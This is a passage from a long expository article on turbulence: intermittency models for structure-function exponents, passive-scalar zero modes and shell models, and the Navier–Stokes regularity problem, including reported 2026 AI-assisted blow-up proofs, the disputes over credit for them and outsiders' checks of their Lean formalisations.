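This formula is useful only if one knows how ε_r varies. Each eddy passes on its energy unevenly, so ε_r is roughly a product of many random factors, one for each step of the cascade. Its logarithm is a sum of random numbers, and because such sums tend towards a Gaussian distribution, Kolmogorov and Obukhov assumed that ln ε_r is Gaussian. They also assumed that its variance σ² grows by the same amount at every step, so that σ² = μ ln(L/r) plus a constant that depends on the large eddies. *Markov Processes linking Thermodynamics and Turbulence* (2015) calls μ the intermittency factor. Kraichnan later objected that ε_r is not really a property of the inertial range, because viscosity dissipates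 the energy at much smaller sizes. He preferred the local flow of energy through the cascade.

For a lognormal quantity whose mean stays at ε,

⟨ε_r^q⟩ = ε^q exp[q(q − 1)σ²/2] ∝ (L/r)^(μq(q − 1)/2)

Setting q = p/3 and writing ζ_p for the exponent of r in S_p gives

ζ_p = p/3 − μp(p − 3)/18

At p = 6, q is 2, so S₆ is proportional to ⟨ε_r²⟩r². Since ⟨ε_r²⟩ grows as (L/r)^μ, the exponent of S₆ is 2 − μ. With μ = 0.25, it is 1.75 instead of K41's 2. At a scale one thousandth the size of the largest eddies, S₆ is 5.6 times as large as K41 predicts.

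The formula can't hold at every order. With μ = 0.25, ζ_p reaches a maximum of about 2.5 at p = 13.5, then falls, and becomes negative above p = 27. But if u_max is the highest speed in the flow, no velocity difference exceeds 2u_max, so the average of |δu|^(p+1) is at most 2u_max times the average of |δu|^p. As r shrinks, the higher average must shrink at least as fast as the lower one, so ζ_p can't decrease with p. It could decrease only if the highest speed grew without limit as Re rises, but that speed would then pass the speed of sound, where the assumption of constant density fails. The error comes from the bell curve, which describes a sum of many random numbers well near its centre but badly in its far tails, and high orders depend on the tails.

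### Fractal models

The β-model, which Uriel Frisch, Pierre-Louis Sulem and Mark Nelkin published in 1978, replaces random factors with a fixed fraction β. Each time the eddies halve in size, the new ones fill only a fraction β of the volume of the old. Active eddies of size r therefore occupy a share (r/L)^(3−D) of the fluid, where β = 2^(D−3). D is a fractal dimension, which is 3 if the eddies fill space. *Volumetric theory of intermittency in fully developed turbulence* (2022) describes D = 0 as the extreme case, in which the number of active eddies stays bounded at every size.

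The same energy must now pass through less fluid, so the active eddies move faster than in K41. Their speed u satisfies

(r/L)^(3−D) u³/r ≈ ε

Multiplying u^p by the active share of the volume gives the exponent:

ζ_p = p/3 + (3 − D)(1 − p/3)

This equals 1 at p = 3, as it should, and D = 2.75 gives 1.75 at p = 6. But ζ_p is still a straight line in p, whereas the measured exponents lie on a curve.

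Giorgio Parisi and Frisch removed this restriction in 1985 by allowing many degrees of roughness at once. In their multifractal picture, velocity differences grow as r^h, where h varies from place to place, and the places with a given h form a set of dimension D(h). That set contributes r^(ph) times its share of the volume, r^(3−D(h)). When r is small, the contribution with the smallest exponent dominates:

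ζ_p = min over h of [ph + 3 − D(h)]

K41 is the special case in which h is 1/3 everywhere. In general, raising p shifts the minimum to rougher and rarer places, which bends the curve. However, the picture does not predict D(h). Some D(h) would fit almost any plausible set of measured exponents, so a good fit is weak evidence that the picture is right.

The equations set some limits on the exponents. Drivas presents a theorem showing that if, as viscosity goes to zero, part of the dissipation gathers on a set with fewer than the four dimensions of space and time, then ζ_p must lie below p/3 for every p above 3. From experiments, Charles Meneveau and Katepalli Sreenivasan estimated that dissipation occupies a set of dimension 2.87 at any moment, or 3.87 if time counts as a dimension. If the theorem's limit is exact near p = 3, the exponents from simulations imply a dimension of 3.85 in space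 and time. The two values agree closely, but the theorem assumes that dissipation is concentrated and does not explain why.

### The She–Leveque formula

In 1994 Zhen-Su She and Emmanuel Leveque proposed a formula without an adjustable constant:

ζ_p = p/9 + 2[1 − (2/3)^(p/3)]

They assumed that successive averages of ε_r follow a regular pattern, which *Generalized scaling in fully developed turbulence* sets out:

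⟨ε_r^(n+1)⟩/⟨ε_r^n⟩ ∝ (⟨ε_r^n⟩/⟨ε_r^(n−1)⟩)^β (ε_r^(∞))^(1−β)

Here ε_r^(∞) is the most intense dissipation, which they took to grow as r^(−2/3). The parameter β is 2/3 and is unrelated to the fraction in the β-model. *Master equation for She-Leveque scaling and its classification* (2017) explains that β = 1 would mean no intermittency and β = 0 the strongest possible. The factor 2 in the formula is three minus the dimension of the most intense structures, so these structures are one-dimensional, such as thin vortices.

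The case p = 6 needs only n = 1. The ratio ⟨ε_r⟩/⟨ε_r⁰⟩ is the mean dissipation, which does not depend on r, so ⟨ε_r²⟩ scales as (r^(−2/3))^(1/3) = r^(−2/9). The exponent for p = 6 is therefore 2 − 2/9, or about 1.78.

| Order p | K41 | β-model, D = 2.75 | Lognormal, μ = 0.25 | She–Leveque |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.70 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 1.33 | 1.25 | 1.28 | 1.28 |
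| 6 | 2 | 1.75 | 1.75 | 1.78 |
| 8 | 2.67 | 2.25 | 2.11 | 2.21 |

The lognormal and She–Leveque values are so close up to p = 6 that the two models are hard to distinguish even with good data at these orders, although their assumptions are quite different. *Generalized scaling in fully developed turbulence* found that the She–Leveque formula agreed very well with the experiments of its time.

More recent simulations allow a stricter test. In *Scaling exponents saturate in three-dimensional isotropic turbulence*, Iyer, Sreenivasan and Yeung (2020) analysed flows in a box at microscale Reynolds numbers up to 1,300. The next table compares their results with the models. It includes the slope of ζ_p at p = 0, which reflects the most common kind of region in the flow, and at p = 3. Drivas cites the simulation value for the slope at p = 3.

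| Quantity | K41 | Lognormal | She–Leveque | Simulations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ζ₂ | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| ζ₁₂ | 4 | 2.50 | 2.94 | 2.7 |
| Slope at p = 0 | 0.33 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.39 |
| Slope at p = 3 | 0.33 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.30 |

Both corrections are far better than K41 at p = 12, but neither is right. In the multifractal picture, the slope of 0.39 at p = 0 is the most common value of h. Since this is above Onsager's threshold of 1/3, most of the fluid may be too smooth to lose energy without viscosity, and the dissipation would then occur in rarer, rougher places.

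A few researchers attribute the departures from K41 to Reynolds numbers that are still too low. Iyer and colleagues answer that ζ₂ settles at 0.72 as Re rises instead of returning to the K41 value of 0.67. Their simulations also satisfy the four-fifths law to within about 1 per cent. The sceptics had doubted that any data satisfied it. These results make a return to K41 at higher Re unlikely, though no simulation can exclude it.

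### Differences across the line

The exponents so far describe longitudinal differences, which are differences in the velocity component along the line between two points. Differences in the components at right angles to that line also have exponents. In a flow of constant density, the two kinds of difference must have the same exponent at p = 2, and most models assume that their exponents are equal at every order.

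In the simulations, they agree only up to about p = 4. Above that, the transverse exponents level off at about 2.2 at a microscale Reynolds number of 650, and at about 2 at 1,300. When the exponent no longer depends on p, the strongest velocity differences do not shrink with distance, so two points very close together may still differ in velocity by as much as the large eddies do. The chance of finding such a jump falls in proportion to r² as the distance r between the points decreases.

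Iyer and colleagues think pressure explains the contrast, because it smooths steep longitudinal differences much more than transverse ones. They suggest the jumps occur across thin sheets of spinning fluid. But jumps across a smooth sheet would give an exponent of 1, as happens where two streams slide past each other. An exponent of 2 fits jumps concentrated along lines, an interpretation they also mention. They leave the direct search for such structures to later work.

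*Saturation and multifractality of Lagrangian and Eulerian scaling exponents* (2023) finds that the exponents for changes in a single moving particle's velocity over time also level off near 2. It calls the mismatch between longitudinal and transverse exponents a critical problem for the theory. The lognormal and She–Leveque models each give a single curve, so neither can match both sets of data. Longitudinal exponents may also level off, but a model by Victor Yakhot puts their limit at 7.66, and testing that would require Reynolds numbers higher than any on Earth.

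### Does turbulence follow power laws?

An exponent has a clear meaning only if S_p follows a power law. Küchler, Bewley and Bodenschatz report in *Observation of Universality in Decaying Turbulence* (2021) that S₂ does not follow one. Their wind tunnel in Göttingen contains sulphur hexafluoride, a heavy gas, at pressures up to 15 bar, which raises Re for the same reason as in the Variable Density Tunnel. A grid with moving parts stirs the gas, and the microscale Reynolds number reaches nearly 6,000.

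They measured the slope of ln S₂ against ln r at each distance. A power law would make this slope constant throughout the inertial range, but it drifted by up to 0.2, several times the difference between K41's 0.67 and the 0.72 from simulations. Above a microscale Reynolds number of about 2,000, however, the drift always had the same form. After the team divided out an assumed power law, the remaining curves agreed to within 3 per cent over a thousandfold range of distances. This supports Kolmogorov's idea that small eddies behave universally, but not the power law he derived from it.

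One possible cause is that turbulence behind a grid decays as it moves downstream, so the time derivative that Kolmogorov dropped is not negligible. Küchler, Bodenschatz and Bewley (2020), in *Scaling in Decaying Turbulence at High Reynolds Numbers*, used a model to remove the effect of decay and obtained ζ₂ = 0.693 ± 0.003. This is close to the lognormal and She–Leveque values, but about midway between the K41 value and the simulations' 0.72 ± 0.004. Decay may not fully explain the drift, because a slightly weaker one also appears in continuously stirred simulations and in the atmosphere.

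### Deriving anomalous exponents for a dye

The models above all start from an assumption about the dissipation or the active eddies. For a related problem, physicists have derived anomalous exponents from the equation of motion. The problem concerns a passive scalar, something that a flow carries without being affected by it, such as a little dye or a slight difference in temperature. If T is its concentration,

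∂T/∂t + (v·∇)T = λ∇²T + f

where λ is the rate of molecular diffusion and f adds fresh dye in patches of size L. In 1968 Kraichnan proposed replacing the turbulent velocity v with a random one that is Gaussian and changes completely from one instant to the next. Its mean square differences grow as r^ξ, with ξ between 0 and 2.

The equation is linear in T, since no term multiplies T by itself, but averaging it still introduces a new unknown, the average of v times T. Because Kraichnan's velocity at each instant is independent of its past, this average is exactly a known coefficient times the gradient of ⟨T⟩. The coefficient is an exact counterpart of Boussinesq's eddy viscosity.

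An even simpler equation shows how closed averages can produce intermittency. Let dT/dt = a(t)T, where a(t) is random and has no memory. Then ln T is Gaussian with a variance that grows as st, where s measures the strength of the randomness, and

d⟨Tⁿ⟩/dt = (n²s/2)⟨Tⁿ⟩

The equation for each average contains no higher-order averages. The growth rate of the nth-order average rises as n² instead of n, so rare large values increasingly dominate the high-order averages.

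In Kraichnan's model, the equation for the average product of T at four points contains only that average and the already known average at two points. Physicists can therefore solve the equations in order, starting with the fewest points. In 1995, Gawędzki and Kupiainen found in *Anomalous Scaling of the Passive Scalar* that the solution for four points has two parts. One has the exponent expected from the units. The other consists of zero modes, functions that satisfy the equation with its right-hand side set to zero, much like the constant that one can add to any integral. Their exponents depend only on the equation and are therefore universal, but the constants that multiply them depend on how dye enters the flow, which is consistent with Landau's objection.

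*Stochastic processes in turbulent transport* (2008) describes a zero mode as a combination of particle positions whose average stays constant while the flow scatters the particles. For four particles that wander independently, one such combination is the squared distance between the first two minus the squared distance between the other two. Both squared distances grow by the same amount on average, so their average difference stays constant.

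When ξ is small, the fourth-order structure function of the dye is

⟨(δT)⁴⟩ ∝ r^(4−2ξ) (L/r)^(4ξ/5)

For ξ = 0.1, the exponent is 3.72, whereas dimensional analysis alone would give 3.80. The dye is intermittent even though the velocity is Gaussian, so the bursts must come from the way the flow carries the dye. In the same year, Michael Chertkov and colleagues found anomalous exponents using a different approximation, which works best when space has many dimensions.

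Real turbulence is far from the case of small ξ. In K41 an eddy of size r mixes at a rate of about r times its speed, or r^(4/3), which corresponds to ξ = 4/3. *Simulating passive scalar advection in rough Kraichnan flows* (2026) notes that approximations of this kind are still the only practical way to calculate the exponents, and Drivas writes that a rigorous understanding of them is still missing. The method does not apply to the Navier–Stokes equations, because there the velocity is correlated in time and transports itself, which brings back the closure problem.

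### Attempts on the velocity itself

Some researchers therefore work with shell models, which keep the nonlinearity but reduce the flow to one or a few numbers for each size of eddy. Neighbouring sizes exchange energy, as in the cascade. *Perturbative anomalous exponents from Kolmogorov multipliers* (2026) calculates exponents for such a model from multipliers, the ratios w between velocities at successive sizes. If the multipliers were independent and each step halved the eddy size, the exponents would be

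ζ_p = −log₂⟨w^p⟩

In K41, w always equals 2^(−1/3), so ζ_p = p/3. If w fluctuates, ζ_p is no longer linear in p. The statistics of w are hard to derive from the model's equations, and the paper does so by treating the departure from K41 as small. *First-principles perturbative theory of anomalous scaling in a stochastic shell model* (2026) does the same for a model whose energy transfer has a random part, and compares the predicted exponents with simulations. These results go further than those for the passive scalar, because the models are nonlinear. But shell models have no geometry, so they cannot contain the sheets or lines that seem to matter in real flows.

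The Russian-American physicist Alexander Migdal makes a much larger claim, about the full equations. His theory describes turbulence that decays without stirring in terms of the circulation, the sum of the velocity along a closed loop. In *Quantum Solution of Classical Turbulence. Decaying Energy Spectrum* (2023), he claims an "exact duality" between decaying turbulence and a solvable quantum theory of particles on a ring. If he is right, the statistics of decaying turbulence follow from the equations without a fitted closure.

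*The Asymptotic State of Decaying Turbulence* (2026) compares Migdal's theory with simulations, but says that the theory avoids the usual empirical assumptions only "modulo an important step". The mathematician Camillo De Lellis has written rigorous remarks on Migdal's loop equation. In *The Quantum Pendulum of Turbulent Flow* (2026), Migdal cites a forthcoming paper that he describes as verified in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. Such a check can establish that his theorems follow from their assumptions, but not that a real decaying flow reaches the state they describe. Migdal lists his own fuller comparison with simulations and experiments as still in preparation.

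## Can solutions of the equations break down, and would the answer explain turbulence?

Averaging over turbulent flows requires solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, and it is far from obvious that smooth solutions in three dimensions last for all time. The regularity problem is whether a flow that starts smooth, with derivatives of every order, stays smooth forever or can blow up, meaning that its speed grows without bound in a finite time. Blow-up can't happen in two dimensions. *Instantaneous Type I blow-up and non-uniqueness of smooth solutions* (2025) credits the proof of this to Jean Leray for a fluid without walls and to Olga Ladyzhenskaya for a fluid with them. The AI company OpenAI announced a three-dimensional blow-up in September 2026 for a fluid under an outside force, and in November two mathematicians claimed one without any force.

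### Leray's weak solutions

Leray, a French mathematician, proved in 1934 that every smooth starting flow has a smooth solution for at least a short time. To get past that time, he accepted a weaker kind of solution, one that satisfies the equations only after averaging against smooth patterns. *Navier–Stokes Existence or Breakdown* (2026) gives the definition. Take any smooth velocity pattern φ that has zero divergence and vanishes outside a bounded region of space and time. Multiply the unforced equation by φ, integrate over all space and time, and move the derivatives from u to φ:

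∫∫ [u·∂φ/∂t + Σ uᵢuⱼ ∂φᵢ/∂xⱼ + ν u·∇²φ] dx dt = 0

The pressure drops out because φ has no divergence. If the formula holds for every such φ, then u is a weak solution. The formula contains no derivative of u, so it makes sense even where u has kinks or jumps.

Leray's weak solutions last for ever from any starting flow of finite energy, and they also obey an energy inequality:

½∫|u(t)|² dx + ν∫₀ᵗ∫|∇u|² dx ds ≤ ½∫|u₀|² dx

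The kinetic energy at any time, plus the heat viscosity has produced by then, never exceeds the initial kinetic energy. In a smooth flow, the two are equal.

Weak solutions are general enough that a starting flow may no longer determine what follows. Buckmaster and Vicol (2019), in *Nonuniqueness of weak solutions to the Navier-Stokes equation*, proved that weak solutions with finite energy are not unique. Their solutions need not satisfy Leray's energy inequality, so requiring it might still pick out a single flow. OpenAI's *Finite Time Blowup for Navier–Stokes* describes a later result that makes this less likely. Dallas Albritton, Elia Brué and Maria Colombo constructed two different flows that both start from rest under the same force and satisfy the inequality. Their force is singular at the first instant, however, so the example does not cover smooth forces.

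### Why a bound on energy is not enough

The energy inequality is the most useful general fact about these flows, but it constrains small eddies too weakly. If u(x, t) solves the unforced equations, so does

u_λ(x, t) = λu(λx, λ²t)

for any positive λ, because every term in the equation gains the same factor λ³. With λ = 10, this gives a copy of the flow that is a tenth of the size, ten times as fast, and finished in a hundredth of the time.

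| Quantity | Change in three dimensions | Change in two dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| Highest speed | × 10 | × 10 |
| Reynolds number | none | none |
| Kinetic energy | ÷ 10 | none |
| Total heat from viscosity | ÷ 10 | none |
| ∫\|u\|³ dx | none | × 10 |

A solution could break down if the flow kept turning into a copy of itself at a tenth of the size. In three dimensions, each copy would need only a tenth of the energy of the one before, and the whole infinite sequence would take 1.01 times as long as the first step. The energy balance does not rule this out. In two dimensions, it does, because each copy would need as much energy as the one before, and viscosity would already have removed some of it.

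A bound on a quantity that does not change under this rescaling gives much stronger control over the flow. One such quantity is ∫|u|³ dx. Luis Escauriaza, Gregory Seregin and Vladimír Šverák proved that an unforced flow stays smooth as long as this integral stays bounded, but nobody knows how to bound it for a general flow.

In 1982, Luis Caffarelli, Robert Kohn and Louis Nirenberg instead limited how large the set of singular points can be. They proved that, for a suitable class of weak solutions, small cylinders in space and time can cover all the singular points. Each cylinder has a radius r and duration r², and the radii can add up to as little as one likes. This allows a single singular point, because one tiny cylinder covers it. It rules out a singular line one metre long, even one that lasts only an instant, because covering the line takes 1/(2r) cylinders, whose radii add up to half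 a metre however small r is. It also rules out a singular point that persists for a second, which needs 1/r² cylinders. Their radii add up to 1/r, which grows as r shrinks. If singularities occur, they are therefore rare and brief.

In 2014 the mathematician Terence Tao showed why standard estimates and energy conservation had not been enough to rule out blowup. After solving for the pressure, one can write the nonlinear part of the equation as a rule that turns two velocity fields into an acceleration. Tao replaced this rule with an average over rotated, rescaled and otherwise altered versions of it. The averaged rule obeys the same standard estimates and also conserves energy, but he found a smooth starting flow from which the solution of the averaged equation blows up in finite time. He built this example from a chain of equations, similar to a shell model but more complicated, in which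 energy passes from each scale to the next smaller one.

Any proof of regularity that used only the energy balance and the standard estimates would also apply to Tao's equation, where regularity fails. A successful proof would have to use something more specific about how a real flow transports itself. Tao also saw his example as a possible route to blow-up in the true equations, because it showed what the chain would have to do.

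### Fefferman's four alternatives

Fefferman's official statement of the problem offers the prize for a proof of any one of four theorems.

| Alternative | Space | Outside force | What the theorem would establish |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Unbounded | None | Every smooth starting flow stays smooth for ever, with bounded energy |
| B | Repeating periodically | None | Every smooth starting flow stays smooth for ever |
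| C | Unbounded | Any smooth force | For some starting flow and force, no solution with bounded energy stays smooth for ever |
| D | Repeating periodically | Any smooth force | For some starting flow and force, no solution stays smooth for ever |

In unbounded space the starting flow and the force must also fade quickly at large distances.

A and B exclude a force, while C and D allow one. A and C could therefore both be true, if some flows break down under a smooth force but none do without a force. A proof of C that relies on a nonzero force would win the prize under the rules as written but leave A undecided. An unforced blow-up would prove C and disprove A, since zero is a smooth force.

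By 2026 few specialists expected A to be true. Tao wrote in a September 2026 blog post, *Finite time blowup with smooth forcing term for the incompressible porous medium*, that mathematicians widely expected blow-up to be possible with a smooth force, and probably without one too.

### Cascades built step by step

The work that led to the 2026 results began with Euler's equations, which have no viscosity to smooth the flow. *Finite-Time Singularity Formation for the Three-Dimensional Euler Equations* (2026) reviews this work. Tarek Elgindi constructed an unforced blow-up from a starting flow whose velocity has a gradient everywhere but is not fully smooth. Diego Córdoba, Luis Martínez-Zoroa and Fan Zheng later constructed one from a starting flow that is smooth except at one point, using a cascade of layers of spinning fluid.

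In the method of Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa, as Tao (2026) describes it, they start with a smooth flow and add a small, localised ripple of much shorter wavelength. The gradients of the larger flow amplify the ripple exponentially until it dominates and amplifies a still finer ripple. The finer ripples barely affect the larger flow, which makes the sequence manageable. If each ripple reaches ten times the gradient of the one before, it amplifies its successor ten times as fast. If the first stage takes one second, all the stages together then take 1 + 0.1 + 0.01 + …, or about 1.11 seconds, and the gradients grow without bound in that time.

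Each ripple must grow from a small disturbance. In an unforced flow, all of these disturbances must be present at the start, and they must be so faint that their sum is still smooth. Viscosity makes this much harder because it wipes out the fine disturbances before they can start to grow. In water, viscosity reduces a ripple with a wavelength of one millimetre to about a third of its strength in a fortieth of a second. An outside force helps because it can introduce each disturbance just before it is due to grow.

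The force must also stay smooth up to the moment of blow-up, and for a long time the forces in known examples did not. *Finite-time blowup of the IPM equation from smooth initial data without forcing* (2026) reports that the force in Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's Euler example has first derivatives but not necessarily second ones. With Zheng, they extended the method to a fluid with an artificially weak form of viscosity. For fluid seeping through a porous medium, Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa already had an example with a force that was smooth in space but only bounded in time, as Alpöge, Buckmaster and Coiculescu recount.

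In early September 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University made the force fully smooth for the porous medium and for Euler's equations. Tao called this "a remarkable achievement". He noted that AI systems had contributed significantly to the arguments and that the pair had formalised the arguments in Lean.

### OpenAI's forced blow-up

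OpenAI's own announcement came 12 hours later, on 8 September, according to Quanta Magazine, and concerned the Navier–Stokes equations themselves, with full viscosity. According to the theorem, for every positive viscosity there is a smooth force, confined to a bounded region of space and a bounded stretch of time, that makes the speed of a fluid initially at rest grow without bound as t approaches 1, while the total kinetic energy stays bounded. This is alternative C, and confining the flow to a bounded region gives D as well.

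The proof begins with a simple trick. Take any flow at all with zero divergence, insert it into the equation, and define the force as whatever is left over:

f = ∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u + (1/ρ)∇p − ν∇²u

The flow then satisfies the equation automatically. It is easy to write down a flow that blows up, but the leftover, called the residual, normally blows up as well. The difficulty is choosing a flow for which the individual terms of the equation become infinite while their sum stays smooth.

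OpenAI starts from a vortex that contracts towards a point. Fluid spirals in towards the axis and leaves along it, upwards on one side of a thin dividing layer and downwards on the other. The fluid spins faster as it moves inwards, as a skater does when she pulls in her arms. Viscosity carries some of this spin back out, but the inflow more than replaces it. If τ = 1 − t is the time left, the core's radius shrinks as τ^(1/2) and its length as τ^(1/2−h), where h is a fixed number between 0 and 1/100, so the core slowly becomes more slender. Its speeds around and along the axis grow as τ^(−1/2−h).

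The other scalings follow from these. The volume is proportional to the radius squared times the length:

τ^(1/2) × τ^(1/2) × τ^(1/2−h) = τ^(3/2−h)

The kinetic energy is proportional to the speed squared times the volume:

τ^(−1−2h) × τ^(3/2−h) = τ^(1/2−3h)

Since 3h is less than 0.03, the last exponent is positive, and the energy in the core tends to zero even as the speed becomes infinite. The next table shows what happens for h = 0.005 when τ falls to a millionth of its earlier value.

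| Property of the core | Power of τ | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Radius | 1/2 | ÷ 1,000 |
| Length | 1/2 − h | ÷ 930 |
| Speed | −1/2 − h | × 1,070 |
| Volume | 3/2 − h | ÷ 930 million |
| Kinetic energy | 1/2 − 3h | ÷ 810 |
| Reynolds number of the rotation | −h | × 1.07 |

If h were zero, the core would shrink exactly as under the rescaling with λ, and the integral of |u|³ over it would stay constant. Escauriaza, Seregin and Šverák had proved that an unforced flow cannot blow up if that integral stays bounded. With a small positive h, the integral grows without bound as τ^(−4h), so the theorem does not rule out the blow-up, though the growth is slow.

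Inside the core, the terms of the equation balance to leading order. Far outside it, the fluid circles the axis while viscosity spreads its rotation, and this flow also solves the equation without a force. But no smooth flow of this type joins the inner and outer flows, and in the ring-shaped region between them the residual becomes infinite as τ goes to zero.

To cancel it, OpenAI fills this ring with brief pulses of rapidly oscillating motion. The pulses' velocity components average to zero around the ring, but products of those components do not. If fluid moving outwards has a surplus of rotation, and fluid moving inwards has an equal deficit, both carry rotation outwards. This transport is a Reynolds stress, the quantity that makes the averaged equations unsolvable in practice. Here, OpenAI already knows which stress would cancel the infinite part of the residual and looks for fluctuations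 that produce it. The stress has two components, one for rotation and one for motion along the axis, so OpenAI uses two families of pulses that produce both in different proportions.

The outside force supplies only an exponentially small seed for each pulse. The pulse grows by drawing energy from the surrounding vortex, partly through the centrifugal effect that Rayleigh identified and Taylor studied between his cylinders. As it grows, the shear of the vortex shortens its radial wavelength. Shorter waves lose energy to friction faster, so damping eventually exceeds growth and the pulse dies away. New pulses replace it at ever smaller scales as the core contracts.

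Cancelling the largest infinite term leaves smaller ones, which the proof removes with a long series of corrections until the remaining force and all its derivatives stay smooth through t = 1. Finally, the proof cuts off the flow at a distance from the axis, which adds only another smooth force. The resulting velocity has no limit at a single point, even though the external force is smooth there.

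According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), an internal AI model found the argument in about 88 hours, with some 10,000 agents working at once. Writing a version in Lean took another 17 hours. Along the way, the model produced a blow-up for Euler's equations without any force, described in OpenAI's *Finite Time Blowup for the Euler Equation*. In November, *Finite-Time Singularity Formation for the Three-Dimensional Euler Equations* announced one for fluid in periodic space.

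The episode also led to a dispute over credit. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Helped Claim the 'Real' Navier-Stokes Proof* that Alpöge and Buckmaster accused OpenAI of scooping them. OpenAI recognises their priority on forced Euler and denies having seen their work before its release, but it cannot rule out that de-identified data from their use of its products helped improve its models.

### The claim without a force

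On 20 November 2026, Buckmaster and Alpöge posted a 79-page paper in which they claim that an unforced flow can blow up under the Navier–Stokes equations. If they are right, alternative A is false, and nobody can object that an external force caused the blowup. Faisal notes that many mathematicians regard the unforced version as the real problem.

The evidence for the unforced blow-up was incomplete when the claim appeared. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* reported in late November that the proof depends on a numerical certificate which the authors had not released. In computer-assisted proofs of this general kind, a program typically finds an approximate solution, then keeps strict bounds on every rounding error to prove that an exact solution lies nearby. Without the certificate, readers can follow the rest of the argument but can't confirm that the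 calculation gives the result it needs. The newspaper also found that nobody outside the team had yet reported confirming that the formal statement in Lean matches the real problem. The unforced blow-up is therefore a serious claim, but outsiders could not fully check it, so it is much less well established than the forced one.

### What outsiders have checked

Even with a proof in Lean, people must judge whether the statement at the top of the file is the theorem that mathematicians care about. They must also judge whether the steps in the file match those in the written paper, which matters to anyone who wants to learn from the proof.

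Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, argue that OpenAI's two versions differ. They begin with a school-level example in which someone tries to prove that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x ≥ −1 by factorising it as (x − 1)(x + 1)². This factorisation is wrong, because at x = 0 it gives −1 instead of 1. When asked to put the argument into Lean, OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra used the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1), without noting the change, and Lean accepted the result. This produced a valid formal proof of a true theorem, but the written proof was still wrong.

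They then compare passages of the Navier–Stokes proof. In the written proof, a lemma about undoing a derivative along a slanted direction bounds the first m derivatives of the answer by the first m + 4 derivatives of the input. The closest result in the Lean code needs the first m + 5, because the two proofs add up an infinite series of waves differently. The versions differ more deeply in a second example, a bound on the work that pressure does across a distant boundary. The Lean version contains an extra quantity, and its proof uses a different argument.

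The extra derivative looks harmless for the theorem, because the functions in question have derivatives of every order and a bound that uses five more is nearly as useful as one that uses four. But the difference means that Lean has not checked that line of the written proof. Bastounis and colleagues accept that the Lean code shows the theorem to be correct, and they do not claim that the written proof is wrong. They object to trusting the 166-page text without ordinary peer review.

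Other mathematicians have started to use the result, which tests it only indirectly. *Local Reynolds number criteria for the regularity of the three-dimensional Navier-Stokes equations* (2026) compares OpenAI's vortex with four conditions under which a flow must stay smooth, and finds no contradiction at leading order. This check could have quickly exposed a gross error, but it takes the scalings from OpenAI's paper as given. *Finite-Time Blowup for Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing, Part I* (2026) and *Finite-Time Blowup for Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing, Part II* (2026) treat the same forced problem in two similar stages, first a shrinking flow and then the pulses that correct it. *On a potential type II singular model of the Navier Stokes equations* (2026), a November paper that rules out a related kind of blow-up, still adds the caveat "if its result is true" when discussing the theorem,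 and concludes that the mechanism must be very delicate.

The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers the million-dollar prize, welcomed the news that the problem "has apparently been settled" in its *Navier-Stokes Announcement* (2026) of 11 September, and described its evaluation as "deliberately unhurried". The rules require a qualifying publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance among mathematicians, according to Unidivers' *Navier–Stokes*. The institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026), of 4 December, deals mostly with a claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis. It refers to "claims" that the Navier–Stokes problem has been settled, but does not mention the unforced paper or announce a prize. OpenAI has said it does not intend to claim the money.

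### Would breakdown explain turbulence?

Even if both blow-ups are correct, neither explains how fast water flows through a main at a given pressure, why puffs in a pipe start to multiply faster than they decay at a Reynolds number of 2,040, or what the exponents ζ_p are. A blow-up theorem concerns one carefully designed flow near one point, while a theory of turbulence concerns the averages of typical flows. The blog post *Navier-Stokes in the news* even calls the properties at stake in the prize problem "of little interest in practice".

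A proof that solutions always stay smooth would not do much to explain turbulence either. Mathematicians have known since Leray that smooth two-dimensional flows stay smooth, but physicists still have not derived the statistics of two-dimensional turbulence from the equations. The toy equation du/dt = −u² shows that the closure problem is just as severe for smooth solutions as for rough ones.

The theorem of Caffarelli, Kohn and Nirenberg makes it unlikely that singularities account for the bursts of intense dissipation that K41 leaves out. At any fixed viscosity, the singular points cannot fill even a short line at a single moment, whereas by Meneveau and Sreenivasan's estimate turbulent dissipation occupies a set of nearly three dimensions. This is consistent with OpenAI's vortex, where the gradient of the main flow grows as the speed divided by the radius. The heat produced in the core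 during the last time τ before the singularity therefore scales as τ^(1/2−3h), as the energy does, and goes to zero.

The equations also stop describing real fluids accurately well before the singularity. In water, a vortex with a Reynolds number of 100 would reach the speed of sound once its radius had shrunk to about 70 nanometres, and at that speed the equations' assumption of constant density fails. The random motion of molecules also disturbs the smallest eddies. OpenAI itself describes a singularity as a point where the equations stop modelling the fluid.

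How special are such flows? Cao, Chi and Nie (2026), in *Density of Forces Producing Navier–Stokes Blowup*, building on OpenAI's result, found that forces which cause blow-up lie arbitrarily close to every smooth force that leaves the flow smooth up to the chosen time. Their method clears a tiny patch of fluid of its motion and places a miniature copy of the blow-up inside. Shrinking the copy by a factor λ multiplies its force by λ³, but the force acts in a smaller space and for a shorter time. Measured by a norm that counts s derivatives, its total size changes as

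λ³ × λ^s × λ^(−3/2) × λ^(−2) = λ^(s−1/2)

This goes to zero for s below 1/2, the same range in which the theorem holds. Forces with this property are therefore "close" only in a sense that ignores strong pushes in very small regions. They may also be rare despite being close to every other force, just as fractions lie arbitrarily close to every number on the line but a number picked at random is almost never a fraction. The result gives no reason to expect wind or a pump to supply such a force.

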